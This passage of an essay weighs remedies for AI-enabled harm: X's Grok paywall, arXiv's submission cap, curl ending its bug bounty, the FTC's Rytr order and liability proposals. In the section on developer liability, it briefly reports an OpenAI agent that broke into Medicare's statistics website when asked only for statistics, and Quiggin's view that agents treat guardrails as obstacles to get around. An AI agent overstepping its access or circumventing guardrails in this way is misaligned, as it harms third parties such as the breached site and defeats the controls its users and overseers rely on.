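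X's paywall angered many people because it seemed to turn abuse into a paid feature. CIR shares that objection but notes that a subscription makes users traceable, since a banned user needs new billing details to come back. People can avoid this by paying in cryptocurrency, but casual abusers are less likely to bother.

X's fee, like ElevenLabs' charge of a dollar a month for voice cloning, may have worked more by ending anonymity than by its price. Supporters of the new-harm thesis can accept this remedy because it makes the act harder, and supporters of the amplification thesis can accept it because it makes the culprit easier to punish.

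### arXiv's limit on papers

On 1 October 2026, the preprint archive arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that October's total was 42,152, a record at the time.

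Submissions rose by 4.4% in the first month of the cap. Doubling in two years means growing by about 3% a month, which would have taken the October total to about 41,500. The actual total was higher, so it gives no evidence that the cap reduced submissions, though it may have done so slightly, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

A limit on each person does little to reduce total submissions if most people are already below it. Suppose 38,000 people submit one paper each and another 500 submit five each, making 40,500 papers (the numbers are invented). A cap of two per person removes 1,500 papers, or 3.7%, which is little more than one month's growth. Colleagues can also divide submissions among themselves, so a team of three can still submit six papers. The cap may still be fair, because it stops a few people from using up the moderators' time, but it doesn't address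 a surge caused by tens of thousands of people each writing slightly more.

arXiv has also tried to change what authors submit. For computer science, it tightened its rules on review articles and position papers and made peer review elsewhere the test of quality, according to The Decoder. This replaces a signal that AI has made cheap with one that still takes somebody's time, although the work moves to journals and conferences that are themselves short of reviewers.

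Another rule punishes the user. arXiv decided to ban authors for a year if they let AI do all the work, the journalist Anthony Ha reports. A single offence is enough, but a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) warns that arXiv may not be able to do this for so many papers. Enforcing the penalty takes far more human time per paper than writing a bad paper with AI does.

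### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws in its software. Some used AI to report flaws that didn't exist, and maintainers had to investigate each one. LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first tried remedies aimed at these people. He added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. When he banned them, they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly worked better, but not well enough.

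At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties. The project believes bounties give people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg said he hoped people would still report real flaws without being paid, ITPro reports.

By April, after curl had ended its bug bounty, the project was welcoming good AI-assisted reports. AI models also became much better at finding flaws in those months, so the change may not be due to the end of the bounty. Some users had been careful from the start. When the bounty ended, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

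LWN's report attributes the trouble to humans, not AI. The bounty's role supports this, because people who invent flaws for money are dishonest or reckless whether or not they use a chatbot. But declarations, bans and shaming, the obvious remedies for a people problem, all fell short, and Stenberg then changed the reward instead.

Better reports can mean more work. Suppose a team takes an hour to reject a false report and eight hours to fix a real flaw. If it receives 20 reports a week and one is real, it spends 27 hours on them. If it later receives only ten a week but six are real, it spends 52 hours. Its workload nearly doubles even though false reports fall from 19 to 4. The extra work is worth doing because every repair makes the software safer, but a volunteer may be just as exhausted. Penalties for careless users can't reduce this work, because the people who sent the real reports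 weren't careless.

### The order against Rytr

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, faced the question of whether to blame a tool in its case against Rytr, a small writing service. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text with more than 40 tools, one of which wrote customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of breaking the law by offering that tool. The case was one of five in a campaign against companies that the agency said had used AI to "supercharge" deception, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

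The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive. A user could enter a few words and receive a review full of specific details unrelated to the input, and some customers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The FTC also argued that the service was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and could harm consumers who had no way to recognise a fake review. The commissioners voted 3–2 for the case, according to the National Law Review, and Rytr settled by agreeing to a ban on selling any service for generating reviews.

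Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, answered that people can also deceive with pencils, printers and billboards, which are legal to sell. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use it to infringe copyright. An honest customer might use Rytr's tool to help with a first draft and then correct it. In Ferguson's view, the maker of such a tool is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to deceive. He also noted that the FTC hadn't identified any published review that Rytr had generated, let alone a false one.

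Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the ban. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted most of his reasoning and added that the ban burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy. The change therefore reflects a new majority and a new policy as well as a legal argument.

Ferguson was right that the FTC had little evidence of harm. But the comparison with a pencil leaves out an important part of the complaint, which is that the software can add a claim its user never thought of. If someone asks for a review of a kettle and the software adds that the kettle still works perfectly after two years, the software has supplied the false statement, and the user has only failed to remove it. This is more like the unread sales report than an ordinary lie. The user is to blame for posting the review, but the tool is part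 of the reason it is false.

The case provides no evidence on whether the ban reduced fake reviews, because the FTC didn't measure them before or after. The ban probably had little effect, since any general chatbot can write a review. Restricting one tool works best when that tool has a feature others lack, such as Grok's built-in public audience.

### Making developers pay

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026), in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, argues that developers should often pay for what their agents do. The title refers to the OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's statistics website. He observes that when network failures at two telephone companies left Australians unable to reach the emergency number, everyone blamed the companies, not their computers. He wants people to treat AI agents the same way.

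Under Quiggin's proposal, whoever made the mistake is liable, whether that is the user who gave the instruction or the developer of the agent. If nobody can work out which, each is liable for the full amount. In that case, a hospital that lost $100,000 in a breach could recover all of it from the developer, which would then have to seek a share from the user. This matters because most users couldn't pay that much, and because large models are too complex for anyone to work out why they acted as they did.

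Quiggin expects liability to make companies ask what could go wrong before they release an agent. He thinks they would usually have to remove abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments, because an agent is built to get around obstacles and will treat a guardrail as another one. This is too pessimistic about guardrails in general. X's restrictions sharply reduced one kind of image, and the experiments on cheating showed that a specific ban could work. But each of these targeted a single, well-defined act, and an agent on the open internet can do harm in ways that nobody thought to forbid.

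The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would apply part of this idea. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The liability rule fits cases like the Medicare breach, in which the user wanted only statistics, but it fits the Grok images badly because the software did what the user intended.

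Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but objects to people who present liability as a reason not to regulate. Liability works after the harm, and only if a victim can identify who caused it and prove a loss. It also doesn't help in some of the clearest cases of the new-harm thesis. If 100,000 people send honest but overlong letters to a complaints office, no court could say whom the people delayed by those letters should sue.

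### The case for punishing only users

One argument for leaving developers alone is that users choose to misuse the tools. A tool may have millions of honest users, and a developer that is liable for every misuse may withdraw it from all of them. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the Rytr case could have a chilling effect on the whole AI industry. The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable for small companies that can't afford a lawsuit. Punishing users also penalizes the people who intended the misuse, which most people think is fair.

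Punishing users works only if somebody can find them and punish enough of them to deter the rest. CIR listed the 20 accounts that made the most abusive requests to Grok. It found some location for 16 of them, in at least ten countries, with one each in Britain and Spain. British police could perhaps have prosecuted one of the 20, whereas X could restrict all of them at once. A rule that punishes only intentional harm also gives the victim no remedy when the user didn't intend the harm, as with the Medicare breach.

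Penalties seem to deter people who are easy to identify and have something to lose, such as the political consultants Daepp and colleagues interviewed in India. But an anonymous person who reports an invented flaw to the curl software project risks losing only an account.

### Remedies and their evidence

The remedies that fit the amplification thesis most naturally are penalties, better education and removing rewards for bad behaviour. There is some evidence that penalties work on people who are easy to trace, but little that they work on anyone else. Removing a reward looks promising in curl's case, although better AI models may explain much of the improvement. The remedies that fit the new-harm thesis are changing the tool, restoring some of the lost friction and holding developers liable. Changing the tool has the best evidence, from Grok, at least for the place where the change was made.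 It can help even where the amplification thesis is right. Friction has a mixed record, since X's paywall cut the number of images but arXiv's cap had no visible effect on submissions. Liability for agents' unintended actions is still mostly a proposal.
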